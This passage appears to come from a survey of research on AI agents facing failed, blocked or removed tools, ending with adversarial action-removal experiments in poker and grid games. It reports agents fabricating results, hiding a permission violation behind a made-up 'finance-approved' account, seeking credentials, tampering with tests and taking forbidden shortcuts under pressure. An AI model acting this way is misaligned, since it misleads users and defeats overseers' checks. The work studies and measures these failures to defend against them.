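An agent can also make up an answer after calling a real tool that fails. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested this with requests for a single value, such as an account balance, that the model could get only from a tool. Their program made the model call the tool and then returned nothing usable, however often the model retried. The main results cover 688 requests and one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

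The researchers counted a reply as dishonest if it gave a value that the tool's output didn't support or declined for a made-up reason, such as a policy that didn't exist. When the system prompt told the model to base its answer on the tool's output, 14.1% of replies were dishonest, nearly all because they gave unsupported values. Without that instruction, the figure was 10.2%.

The rate of dishonest replies depended mainly on whether the tool reported its failure. When the tool returned an error, none of the replies under the first prompt was dishonest. When it reported success but did not return the value, the rate ranged from 3.5% if the output broke off early to 45.3% if the word "redacted" replaced the value. Some dishonest replies repeated the unusable text, for example by giving a balance of "#Zx!!". A user would probably notice that, so the rates overstate how often people would be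 misled.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) studied longer tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. They ran four agents on 30 tasks, each with a second route to the answer, and made a tool fail in one of nine ways. A separate model compared each final answer with the correct one.

In 2,100 runs, the agents gave the right answer 45.6% of the time, failed honestly 37.1% of the time and fabricated an answer 17.3% of the time. Fabrication rates ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. A capable agent may still fabricate often. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated an answer in 19.0% of runs.

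| Failure | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

In one run, the tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

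The researchers kept the tasks and the point of failure the same and changed only what the failing tool returned, to check that the content of the reply caused the difference. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result and 16.0% with an explicit denial. They were also right more often after a denial (60.5%) than after partial data (42.0%), which suggests that a clear refusal leads agents to look for another way to do the task.

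Kaynar and colleagues argue that agents fabricate because they accept bad data when they first see it, rather than because of repeated failures. When failures never cleared, agents that retried at most once fabricated in 20.7% of runs, compared with 7.0% for those that retried three or more times. Part of this gap comes from how the runs are grouped. Partial data doesn't look like a failure, so an agent has no error to retry, and all of those runs fall into the low-retry group. The experiment that varied the reply is better evidence for their claim.

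When the researchers stopped the agents from writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that reasoning increases invented tool calls, because the two studies measure different mistakes. Reasoning may help an agent notice that a table looks incomplete and also make it more likely to call a tool. No experiment has measured both effects in the same models.

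### Visible and hidden removal

If we define cancelling by its result, a tool that seems to work but returns only part of the data removes an option with no visible sign. An attacker who wants the agent to give a wrong answer rather than none would therefore do better to return plausible but incomplete data than to block the tool.

Sethi and colleagues suggest that defenders put a program between the tool and the model to convert unusable results into explicit errors. They didn't test it, but judging by their results, it would probably help where software can recognise the problem, as with empty or redacted values. A truncated table that looks complete is harder to catch unless the server also sends the expected number of rows.

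Instructions have the same limitation. When Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never make up a value, fabrication after permission errors fell from 15% to 6%. When agents received partial data, fabrication didn't fall (38% before and 40% after), presumably because the instruction doesn't help if an agent fails to detect that rows are missing.

The researchers also added a second model and checking software, which compared the agent's answer with what its tools had returned. This lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% with partial data. The $32,000 total would pass such a check because it matches the rows the agent received.

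An agent may fabricate an answer even when it can see that an action failed. After an explicit denial, Llama-3.1-8B did so in 33% of runs, while DeepSeek-V4 never did. Longer tasks may also make fabrication easier, since the agent has other data it can use to assemble a wrong answer.

Removing a tool from the list gives the model less information than an error would, but more than a silent failure. For example, the model can see that it has no cancel tool, but it isn't told that one used to exist or that cancelling is now impossible. The models that Yin and colleagues tested could see that they had no tools, and many invented one anyway. Listing a tool as unavailable might work better than deleting its entry, but none of these studies tried it.

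### Coding agents that can't finish

Whether a workaround is permitted or crosses a boundary depends on who has authorised it. Kaynar and colleagues' test environment normally stopped agents from changing the permissions on a locked file. When the researchers allowed this, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers on the locked-file tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Changing the permissions would cross a boundary if the file's owner had locked it on purpose.

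*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents attempt unauthorised workarounds. Its benchmark, ImpasseBench, takes 102 software repairs that an agent could normally complete and adds one of 12 obstacles to each. Six of the obstacles are persistent barriers that only someone outside the environment can remove, such as a source file that the agent can't edit. Some of the others clear when the agent tries again, and some prevent it from testing a repair but not from writing one.

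Eight models attempted each combination of task and obstacle twice, with a limit of 80 steps. In one version, the agent could edit files, run commands and end the task, and it could mark its work as unverified. The other version added an escalation tool and an instruction to use it for persistent problems. The tool ended the run and sent a person a report on the obstacle and the help the agent needed.

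For each obstacle, the researchers defined in advance which observations would give an agent enough evidence that it was stuck. When the barrier was persistent and agents had no escalation tool, they reached this point in 98.6% of runs, after an average of 7.5 steps. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34.0% kept going until they hit the step limit.

Some of those calls were unsafe. The researchers counted a call as unsafe if it sought login credentials or tried to tamper with the tests that check the repair, even if the environment refused it. Under persistent barriers, all of the unsafe calls came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

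The table shows the share of runs with at least one unsafe request and how often each model used an escalation tool when it had one. Some values were calculated from the changes and counts in the paper.

| Model | Unsafe without the tool | Unsafe with the tool | Runs that used the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 18.0% | 4.4% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.2% | 0% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.1% | 0% | 90.8% |
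| Kimi K2.5 | 3.3% | 0% | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 0% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0% | 0% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0% | 0% | 19.7% |

Overall, when agents had the tool, the share of runs with an unsafe request fell from 3.89% to 0.68%, and the share that reached a limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. More than half of the unsafe runs without the tool came from Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the overall rate depends heavily on which models the researchers chose. The rise for Claude Haiku 4.5 was two runs out of 543 and is probably due to chance.

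The Qwen models never made an unsafe request even though they seldom escalated. They usually ended the task and marked the repair as unverified, which was also an honest way to stop.

### What escalation costs and what it achieves

An agent that can easily hand over its task may do so too early. In ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent escalated a fault that would have cleared after two failed calls. Terra's success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, but the drop didn't meet the study's threshold for statistical significance.

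The person who receives the report also needs enough information to act. Chen and colleagues had a language model rate 3,149 reports, and it judged 74.1% sufficient. Nearly all the reports clearly described the obstacle and the help needed. The weaker ones mostly failed to explain how much of the repair the agent had finished or tested.

For Qwen3-Coder 30B, which rarely used the tool, the researchers added a program that detected signs of a barrier and reminded the model to review what it could still do. On a separate set of tasks, the model then escalated in 42.5% of runs with persistent barriers, up from 16.3%. When it escalated by reporting a barrier, a script removed the barrier and let it continue, so the share of repairs it completed rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

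### Blocked routes with a shortcut nearby

Most barriers in ImpasseBench leave an agent with no easy way through, but *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave agents a shortcut that worked. Each of its seven office and computing tasks had an official procedure and a quicker route that the rules usually prohibited. In one task, an agent had to keep a cloud service within its budget, and the shortcut was to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

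Ten models attempted eight versions of every task three times. Each row below compares two versions and gives the change in how often agents took the shortcut:

| Change | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Official route blocked | +15.7 |
| Shortcut permitted | +6.2 |
| Rule against the shortcut made vague | +4.8 |
| Task described as critical | 0.0 |
| Existential stakes added to a critical task | −0.5 |
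| Permitted shortcut made useless | −7.6 |

Blocking the official route raised the number of runs in which the agent took a shortcut from 4 to 37 out of 210, but most agents with a blocked route left the task unfinished. In the budget task, for example, GLM-5.1 took the other team's credits, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and stopped.

Across all versions, agents took the shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs, including some in which the rules allowed it. The researchers reviewed these cases and confirmed 83. In 74 of them, the agent tried the official route first. In 69, it had opened the policy or another document that described the limits, so ignorance of the rules can't explain most of the violations.

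Some agents also crossed a boundary and then gave a made-up account of what they had done. Gemini 3 Flash took credits without permission, then called this a "finance-approved credit transfer" in its final answer. A user who read only the final answer would have had no reason to investigate.

### Differences between models and tasks

How a blocked agent behaves depends heavily on the model. The Gemini models stand out in both studies of boundary crossing. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took shortcuts in 17.3% and 16.7% of runs, and together they account for two-thirds of the cases in *Instrumental Choices*. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut.

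The task matters too. Gemini 3.1 Pro made unsafe requests in only 4.2% of ImpasseBench runs with persistent barriers. The studies measure different things, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but one likely reason for the gap is that the shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices* were available and worked. Three of the seven tasks produced 85% of the cases, and making a permitted shortcut useless almost eliminated its use.

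These results come from a small set of situations with short time limits and no real users. Some agents may also behave better because they recognise that they are being tested. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found 11 runs in which an agent clearly said it was being tested, but they couldn't detect agents that recognised this without saying so.

### Pressure

*Instrumental Choices* found that telling an agent its task was critical made no difference. But *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) found that agents followed fewer rules under pressure. Jiang and Tang added strict rules to existing agent tests and wrote tasks in which following the rules conflicted with the user's goal. GPT-4o satisfied an average of 71.1% of the rules that applied at each step under low pressure and 54.5% under high pressure. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average fell from 69.2% to 46.8%.

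In one example, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without air travel. It searched for trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, and booked a flight as an exception because the trip was urgent. When the researchers removed the urgency but still left no permitted route, the agent reported that none was available.

The results of the two studies are compatible. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested higher stakes and a blocked official route separately, but not together. Urgency may have little effect on an agent that can finish its task within the rules, and more effect on one that can't. The Tokyo example fits this explanation, but it is a single case. Jiang and Tang's larger comparison doesn't separate the two causes, because its high-pressure tasks could be both more urgent and harder to complete within the rules.

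Asking the model to criticise its own plan before acting didn't help. GPT-4o's adherence still fell from 70.9% to 52.9%. Withholding signs of urgency and failure from the part of the system that made the plan reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop in adherence from 22 percentage points to about 13, but made only a small difference for GPT-4o. All the models in this study are old, and newer ones may respond differently.

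### Rules files and gates

Developers often put instructions for coding agents in a rules file, which the agents read along with the code. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared such a file with a gate, a program outside the model that blocks forbidden requests. The study tested three coding agents with their usual permission prompts switched off. In one situation, the approved route refused the agent's request, and the documentation mentioned an older route that the agent was not supposed to use. The other situations tempted agents with a destructive shortcut, a planted instruction or an unnecessary software package.

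The gate covered every situation except the package. Agents tried to cross a boundary in five of the 90 runs behind the gate, and it stopped all of their requests. All five runs used the coding agent OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. Three had no rules file and two had one, but five runs are too few to show whether the file helped.

Agents did not always report the problem, even when the approved route returned a refusal. They tried the forbidden route in at least one of the 15 runs without a rules file and in none of the 15 runs with one. The first figure is inferred by subtracting the attempts in the other situations from the total.

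Without a gate, forbidden requests reached the test service in 7 of 45 runs, although the service refused three of them. The comparison is flawed because an error in Dhuri's program made all the runs without a gate use a third, neutral file. The gate prevented attempts from succeeding, but the study can't show whether it made agents less likely to try. Agents in ImpasseBench also kept making unsafe requests in an environment that could refuse them.

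Enforcement prevents harm more reliably than it changes what the agent chooses. A gate also stops only the actions its rules cover, and would not prevent an agent from reporting a result it never obtained.

### Whether an option to report prevents harm

If agents cross boundaries partly because they have no acceptable way to stop, removing the option to report should make harm more likely. The ImpasseBench results fit this claim, but the study didn't vary that option alone. Agents without the escalation tool could still end the task and explain what they couldn't verify. The tool also came with an instruction to hand over persistent problems, so the fall from 3.89% to 0.68% reflects both. Testing the instruction without the tool would show how much each contributed.

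In a small follow-up, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated the blocked-route versions of three tasks with the two Gemini models, which took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Adding an approved way to report the obstacle reduced this to 4 of 18. But reminding agents of the policy had the same effect, and so did stating the limit in the prompt. The option to report may therefore have worked because it gave agents an alternative to the shortcut, or only because it drew their attention to the rules.

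Sethi and colleagues found some evidence that models reply more honestly when they have an explicit option to report failure. When the researchers told the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" as the status of the tool call before answering, dishonest replies fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Telling it to check the tool's output, without giving it a failure status to choose, lowered the rate only to 6.5%.

The difference suggests that naming failure as an acceptable answer adds to the benefit of the check. However, the more effective instruction also listed what counts as a failure, and the study measured honesty rather than unsafe actions. Every tool call in the benchmark failed, so the results don't show how often the model would mistake a good result for a failure.

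The other experiments don't test the claim. Yin and colleagues removed the necessary tool but left the model free to say it was missing. Jiang and Tang varied pressure, and Dhuri varied rules and enforcement. The work on fixed answer formats comes closest to removing the option to object, but it measured refusals of hazardous questions rather than what a blocked agent does next.

The evidence is therefore stronger that adding a clear way to report helps than that removing one causes harm. All of these agents could still explain themselves in plain text. A travel assistant whose only actions are {search, pay} cannot, so it could behave worse than they did. Testing this would require giving agents the same task, obstacle and instructions, and changing only whether they can ask, stop or explain.

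## How much damage a well-chosen removal can do

In the experiments on blocked agents, researchers took away an option to see how the agent would react. An adversary would take away the option whose loss does the most harm. In a May 2026 preprint, Kujur, an independent researcher, measured how much the choice of option matters in small games where a program can test thousands of removals.

### Two nested problems

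The victim is a program that learns a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It learns by self-play, playing both sides and improving from the results. The adversary controls the mask instead of playing, and tries to minimize the victim's average result.

This puts one problem inside another. The inner problem is the victim's: find the strategy π that earns the most with the actions the mask M leaves. The outer problem is the adversary's: find the mask under which even that strategy earns the least, while removing actions in at most k situations. If V is the victim's expected result, the two problems are

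inner: π*(M) = the strategy π that maximises V(π, M)

outer: M* = the mask M that minimises V(π*(M), M), with removals in at most k situations

A mask's harm becomes clear only after the victim has adapted to it, so Kujur's program alternates between letting the victim adapt and adjusting the adversary. The victim plays 500 games under the current mask, and the program then makes the adversary more likely to repeat removals that were followed by poor results for the victim. This cycle repeats 20 to 25 times. Unless stated otherwise, the mask removes one action in each situation it affects.

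Mathematicians call problems of this kind interdiction and have studied them since the 1950s, at first for military purposes, according to *Interdiction of minimum spanning trees and other matroid bases* (2024). *Interdiction of a Markovian Evader* (Gutfraind, Hagberg and colleagues, 2010) studies a version in which an interdictor with a limited budget cuts links in a network before an evader tries to cross it. Kujur's games add hidden information and an opponent who also learns.

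### Reach and value gap

Suppose the adversary removes the victim's best action in a single situation h. In games that never reach h, nothing changes. In games that do, the victim has to settle for another action. Two numbers therefore determine the average loss. The reach probability ρ(h) is the chance that a game arrives at h. The value gap δ(h) is the difference in expected result between the best action and the one left after removal. If everything else stays the same,

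expected loss = ρ(h) × δ(h)

An adversary that can afford k removals would estimate this product for every situation and pick the k largest. Here is an example with three situations:

| Situation | Reach probability | Value gap | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

The most damaging single removal is in situation A, where the victim loses 1.0. When the removal is in a random situation, the victim loses about 0.53 on average. Situation C arises most often and situation B has the largest gap, but a removal in either does less damage than one in A.

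The advantage of choosing well shrinks as the budget grows. With two removals, the adversary can cause a loss of 1.5, compared with an average of 1.05 for random removals. With three, there is nothing left to choose, so the loss is 1.58 either way. These figures assume that a random removal always hits the best action. If each situation had three actions and the removal were equally likely to hit any of them, a single random removal would cause an average loss of only about 0.18.

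### Kuhn poker

The smallest game in the study is Kuhn poker, which uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card. A player can pass or bet one more chip, and passing in reply to a bet means folding. The victim moves first and can face six situations, since it can hold any of the three cards either at the start or after passing and seeing the opponent bet.

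Each situation has two actions, so a mask that covers all six determines every move. The adversary learned a mask that made the victim pass with a jack and then call any bet, although a jack can never win. With a king, the victim had to pass and then fold to any bet, although a king can never lose. With a queen, it had to bet at once.

An opponent who has learned these rules can bet after every pass, winning two chips when the victim holds a jack and one when the victim holds a king. With a queen, the victim loses half a chip on average, so its overall average loss is about 1.17 chips per hand. The players in the experiment choose a random action 15% of the time, which lowers the expected loss to about 1.04. The measured result was −1.01, compared with −0.02 without a mask.

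Kujur also varied the budget and averaged ten runs at each level:

| Situations masked (k) | Targeted removal | Random removal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 1 | −0.21 | −0.02 |
| 2 | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| 3 | −0.25 | −0.21 |
| 4 | −0.28 | −0.41 |
| 5 | −0.72 | −0.66 |
| 6 | −0.98 | −0.92 |

Removing a single targeted action caused measurable damage, unlike removing one at random. But the damage was only about a fifth of that caused by a full mask, and targeting had almost no advantage over random removal by k = 3.

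At k = 4, random removal did more damage, and the difference is too large to be noise. Kujur doesn't explain this, but the way the program applies the budget may be the cause. It learns a mask for all six situations, then keeps the k removals with the highest confidence. But some removals do most of their harm in combination. Forcing a player with a king to fold to a bet does much more damage if the player also had to pass first, so the most damaging set of four removals need not be part of the most damaging set of six.

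The random mask may also not have been fully random. At k = 6, all ten runs gave almost exactly −0.92, though different masks should give different results. A victim that always passes and folds would lose about that much to an opponent who bets after every pass, except that 15% of the time the opponent chooses at random. The program may therefore have picked the situations at random but always left "pass" available.

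### Larger poker games

Leduc poker has six cards, three actions and two rounds of betting. Kujur enlarged its deck to 10, 20 and 40 cards. The victim was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action, and the adversary was a neural network too. The results are averages of five runs:

| Cards | Victim's situations | No removal | Random removal | Targeted removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
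| 6 | about 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 |
| 10 | 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 |
| 20 | 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 |
| 40 | 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 |

In the largest game, the victim's result under targeted removal was 4.8 times as bad as under random removal. Kujur reports that this ratio grows with the complexity of the game, starting from 2.2. Nearly all the growth comes between the 6-card and 10-card games, mainly because random removal did less harm in the 10-card game, and the ratio barely changes in larger games.

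The ratios also compare results rather than the losses the masks caused. Measured as a drop from the result without removal, targeted removal did 5.8, 6.0 and 5.4 times as much damage as random removal in the three larger games, with no upward trend. The evidence for a large gap between targeted and random removal is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the gap keeps growing.

These results don't show what an adversary could do with only a few removals, which only the Kuhn experiments test. In separate 6-card experiments, the adversary removed an action in about 48 or 65 of the roughly 70 situations that arose in play. The larger targeted mask gave a result of −2.32, compared with −1.03 for a random mask covering the same number of situations. Kujur concludes that the choice of situations is what matters. But a mask that covers most situations leaves little choice among them, so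 the choice of which action to remove in each probably mattered more.

All the learning methods did badly under targeted removal, but some did worse than others. In 6-card Leduc, simple Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values, fell to −3.50. The table-based form of neural fictitious self-play, which averages over its past strategies, fell to −1.58.

The exact sizes of these losses are uncertain. Other experiments with Q-learning in 6-card Leduc gave results between −2.30 and −2.65, and a single run in the appendix ended at only −0.40. Targeted removal did more damage than random removal whenever the study compared them in Leduc.

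An adversary can do serious damage with public information alone. In the main experiments, the adversary could see the victim's private card. When the adversary could see only the betting and the shared card, the victim's result in 6-card Leduc was −1.71, compared with −2.30 when the adversary saw everything and −0.98 under random removal.

### Games on a grid

Kujur also tested two games without cards. In the first, the victim crosses a 5 × 5 grid to reach a goal while a predator tries to intercept it. The victim can move in four directions or stay put. Its average result was +0.70 without removal, +0.04 with random removal and −0.58 with targeted removal. Targeted removal did more damage even though it removed at most one action per turn, while the random mask removed each action with a probability of 30%, or 1.5 actions per turn on average.

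Always removing "up" had no effect, because the victim found another route. Its average result was +0.71.

In the second game, two players compete to collect four resources on a 4 × 4 grid. Targeted removal lowered the victim's result by 0.13 and random removal lowered it by 0.10, so careful targeting added little. Always removing "up" raised the victim's result by 0.32. Kujur doesn't explain the improvement, but having fewer actions may have made the game easier to learn, since it has more than 18,000 situations.

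### Training under removal

In 6-card Leduc, further training under a mask made a Q-learning victim do worse rather than helping it recover. When Kujur applied the mask to a victim that had already finished training, its result fell from +0.05 to −0.58. When the victim continued training under the mask, its result fell to −2.65. A victim trained from scratch under the finished mask scored −2.71.

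More practice made things worse for the victim because the opponent was learning too. The victim could only make the best of its remaining actions, while the opponent learned to exploit how predictable they were. If an agent has no opponents, or has opponents that don't adapt, −0.58 is probably a better guide to the damage than −2.65.

Kujur also tried training victims to withstand removal. Making actions unavailable at random during training (random dropout) improved the result under attack from −2.45 to −1.82, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap, so this modest benefit is uncertain. Training under a set of fixed random masks did not help, giving −2.64.

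Training on random failures has also had a limited effect on language-model agents. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made tools fail at random and blocked some for a whole task. Success rates fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of seven models and ten task groups, by up to 46.7 percentage points.

The researchers then trained a model with 4 billion parameters on tasks with such failures. Failures had cut the model's success rate on new shopping tasks from 64.3% to 20.1%. Training raised it to 26.4%, while giving the untrained model a list of alternative tools and advice on when to retry raised it to 36.9%. No adversary chose these failures, so the gains might be smaller under a targeted attack.

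### When the players adapt

In a preprint, Kujur presents ρ(h) × δ(h) as a lower bound on the damage from one removal, and a sum of such products as an upper bound on the damage from several removals. Kujur acknowledges that these bounds ignore interactions between situations. They can also fail when either player adapts.

Suppose a victim can take a route worth 10 points, which ends at a door, or another route worth 9. It always takes the first, so the door's reach probability is 1. If the adversary removes the option to open the door and the victim gets nothing there, the value gap is 10 and the formula gives a loss of at least 10. But a victim that learns will switch to the other route and lose only 1.

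An adaptable opponent can make the loss larger than the formula predicts. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the victim wins a point if the coins match and loses one if they don't. When both players choose at random, heads and tails are worth the same to the victim, so the value gap is zero and the formula predicts no loss from removing tails. But the opponent will soon notice that the victim always shows heads, and will then win every round by showing tails. Bluffing in poker is vulnerable in the same way, because it works only if the opponent can't tell which bets are bluffs.

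Adding up the losses from separate removals also leaves out the value of backups. The travel assistant can cancel a ticket with either the airline's cancel tool or the cancellation form on the website, so removing one does almost no damage, but removing both leaves the user with an unwanted ticket.

Research on interdiction avoids these errors by working out the other party's best response to a whole set of removals. Vorobeychik and Pritchard (2018), in *Plan Interdiction Games*, reverse the usual roles. A network's defender removes some of a hacker's options, for example by fixing software vulnerabilities, and the hacker then plans around the gaps. If S is the set of fixes, c(S) their cost and π(S) the hacker's best plan once they are in place, the defender maximises

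V(S; π(S)) − c(S)

where V is the value of the outcome to the defender. This accounts for rerouting and backups, but the calculation quickly becomes difficult in large networks, especially when the defender doesn't know what the hacker can do.

The product of reach and gap is therefore better as a first guess at where to remove an action than as a bound on the damage. Kujur tested it in Kuhn poker by removing the victim's best action in the three situations with the highest products. The victim scored −0.29, compared with −0.19 after three random removals and −0.22 against the learned adversary. This is the expected order, but the confidence intervals overlap.

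Kujur also found a correlation of about 0.8 between the victim's result and how much choice the mask left it, weighted by reach. This is weak evidence for the targeting rule, because a larger budget reduces both the victim's choice and its result. The two would be correlated even if the adversary chose its targets badly.

### Removal compared with perturbation

Kujur compared removing actions with perturbing them in Kuhn poker, giving both adversaries the same amount of training. The victim scored −1.01 under removal and −0.24 under perturbation, and Kujur concludes that removal is four times as damaging.

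The comparison favours removal because the game has only two actions, so taking one away in every situation leaves the victim no decisions to make. Removing one of five actions would leave four, but the study does not compare removal with perturbation in any of its larger games.

An adversary that perturbs actions can also control every move if nothing limits it. In the model of Tessler and colleagues, this happens at α = 1, when the adversary chooses every action. It could then copy the moves that any mask would force, so it could do at least as much damage as the mask.

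It is unclear why the perturbing adversary did so much less harm. Kujur doesn't specify whether the action the adversary substituted could depend on which action the victim had chosen. If it could, the adversary could have changed every fold into a call and left the calls alone, which would have the same effect as removing "fold". In that case, the adversary may have learned badly. If the adversary could only swap the two actions in a given situation, the victim could learn to choose the opposite of what it wanted.

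Regardless of the exact numbers, this suggests that a victim can learn to correct for a predictable disturbance but can't restore a missing option by learning. Measuring how much this difference matters would require a game with more than two actions in which both adversaries interfere with the same number of decisions.

### Who has these powers

Kujur's adversary sees each situation and removes an action before the victim chooses, and the action it removes differs from one situation to the next. The victim can't tell that an action is missing. The adversary also trains against the victim for thousands of games.

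The host of a language-model agent comes closest to having all of these powers, because it sees the whole conversation and decides which tools to pass on. Some software already changes the list of tools at every step. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) describes a filter that shows the model only the tools it judges would move the task forward. The filter is meant to prevent mistakes, but someone who took control of it could hide the tool that matters most. A model provider also sees each request and can decline it.

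Other controllers have less information or less precise control. An MCP server can't see the whole conversation or change its tool list for one connection, but it can make a tool fail for selected requests, which in practice removes the action. An airline can do the same with its booking system. Like the adversary that couldn't see private cards, both may still be able to do considerable harm with partial information.

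Governments usually act more broadly. The US directive on Fable 5 led Anthropic to withdraw the model in every situation, which resembles always removing "up". The amount of harm depends on whether the agent has another route.

Practice is the hardest requirement for an attacker to meet, since thousands of failed tasks would attract attention. But the attacker might practise on a copy of the agent. In Kuhn poker, a mask that an adversary learned against one victim did at least as much damage to new victims trained in the same way. It also harmed a victim that used a different learning method, but less severely.

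Some attackers can do damage without controlling the action mask. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attacker that joins the game as another agent. It looks for the moments when a mistake would hurt the victim most and acts to provoke one, while all of the victim's actions remain available.

### Tests on language-model agents

No independent replication of Kujur's experiments is known, although one would take little computing time. The runs for the largest poker game took about 17 minutes on a desktop computer.

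The study shows that in small competitive games, what is removed can matter far more than how much. Its results can't predict the damage to a deployed agent, because none of the games has more than five actions, while an agent may have dozens of tools, some of them interchangeable. Most agents also don't face an opponent who benefits from every mistake. But a long task may have many steps where one missing tool would end the task.

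The closest adversarial test is by Jawad and Brunel, in which an attacker adds many fake tools, each chosen to cover as many expected requests as possible. An average of 145 fakes chosen this way hid every genuine tool for 91% of requests, whereas 200 fakes not aimed at particular requests never hid them all. Targeting therefore mattered a great deal here too, but the study only measured which tools the agent saw and selected, so it doesn't show how many tasks the agent failed to complete.

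Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, removed tools deliberately, though without an adversary. They ran three leading models on existing tasks, recorded the tools each used when it succeeded, and removed the ones that all three had used. This produced 1,036 altered tasks from 2,327 originals. People checked 283 of the altered tasks and confirmed that 268, or 94.7%, could no longer be done with the remaining tools.

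In Kujur's terms, each of these removals had a value gap equal to the whole task. The researchers kept only tasks for which they could find a shared set, so this doesn't show that most tasks depend on one crucial tool. They also didn't remove random tools for comparison.

Before starting each altered task, nine models then had to judge whether it was possible. They wrongly went ahead with between 23.5% (GPT-5.5) and 73.9% (Qwen3.5-9B) of the tasks. When one model planned and another carried out the plan, the rate fell to between 2.6% and 19.6%, possibly because the planner had to list the necessary tools first.

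Even so, the models correctly answered many of the supposedly impossible tasks. GPT-5.5 did so on 223 of the 1,036. In 91 of 100 such cases that the researchers examined from across the models, the model had called none of the necessary tools. The original tasks were public, so the answers may have been in the training data, and a removal does less damage when a model can answer from its training alone.

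Other studies have removed tools to find out which ones an agent needs. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) gives a measure similar to the value gap, in which a tool has positive utility if including it makes a correct answer more likely. In *Zephyrus* (2025), a weather agent without its forecasting tool got none of the sampled forecasting tasks right. Removing its climate simulator slightly improved its results on easier tasks, because the agent had sometimes used the simulator for short-term forecasts. In *MADE* (2026), an agent that searched for new materials did better without a tool for scoring candidates.

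The loss also depends on which actions remain. In *LEGION* (2026), GPT-5.5 investigated security incidents in a company's data. Taking away its specialised detection tools made little difference, because it could still query the database directly.

The most damaging removal can differ between models. *AgentVista* (2026) tested two models on questions about images, with tools for searching the web and for editing and analysing the images:

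| Tools available | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.3% | 17.7% |
| Search only | 26.3% | 13.4% |
| Image tools only | 20.1% | 17.2% |
| None | 18.2% | 13.4% |

Removing search lowered Gemini's score by about seven percentage points and Claude's by about half a point. Removing the image tools lowered Gemini's score by one point and Claude's by about four. An attacker who had practised on one of these models would therefore have picked the wrong tool to remove from the other. Kujur's masks worked on new victims, but those victims had learned the same small game, in which a jack is always the worst card.

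## What can be guaranteed when actions may disappear

Kujur's product of reach and value gap estimates where removing an action will do the most damage, but it doesn't set an upper limit on that damage. Two other bodies of theory offer limited guarantees. Online learning theory covers an agent that makes the same sort of choice many times, and limits how much worse the agent does than a simple strategy picked with hindsight. Planning theory covers a single task and identifies plans that can still succeed after a given number of actions have failed.

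### Regret when options come and go

Suppose the travel assistant buys a ticket every day from one of three websites, X, Y and Z, some of which turn it away on some days. This is an example of the sleeping-experts problem, in which an action is "awake" when it is available and "asleep" when it isn't. In each of T rounds, an adversary decides which of K actions are available and assigns each one a loss between 0 and 1. The learner sees which actions are available, chooses one and incurs its loss. Sleeping bandits is a harder version, in which the learner never finds out the losses of the actions it didn't choose.

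If the adversary makes every action expensive, no learner can do well. Researchers therefore measure regret, which is the learner's total cost minus that of a comparison strategy chosen after the last round. Let M_t be the set of actions available in round t, a_t the learner's choice and c_t(a) the cost of action a. The regret against a single action a counts only the rounds in which a was available:

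R(a) = Σ [c_t(a_t) − c_t(a)], summed over the rounds in which a ∈ M_t

The regret against the best ranking compares the learner with a fixed order of preference over all K actions. A ranking σ always takes its highest available action, σ(M_t), so

R_rank = Σ c_t(a_t) − min_σ Σ c_t(σ(M_t))

Four days with the three websites show the difference. A cost of 0 means a good fare and 1 means a bad one:

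| Day | X | Y | Z | Learner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | closed | Y |
| 2 | closed | 0 | 1 | Z |
| 3 | 0 | closed | 1 | X |
| 4 | closed | 0 | 1 | Y |

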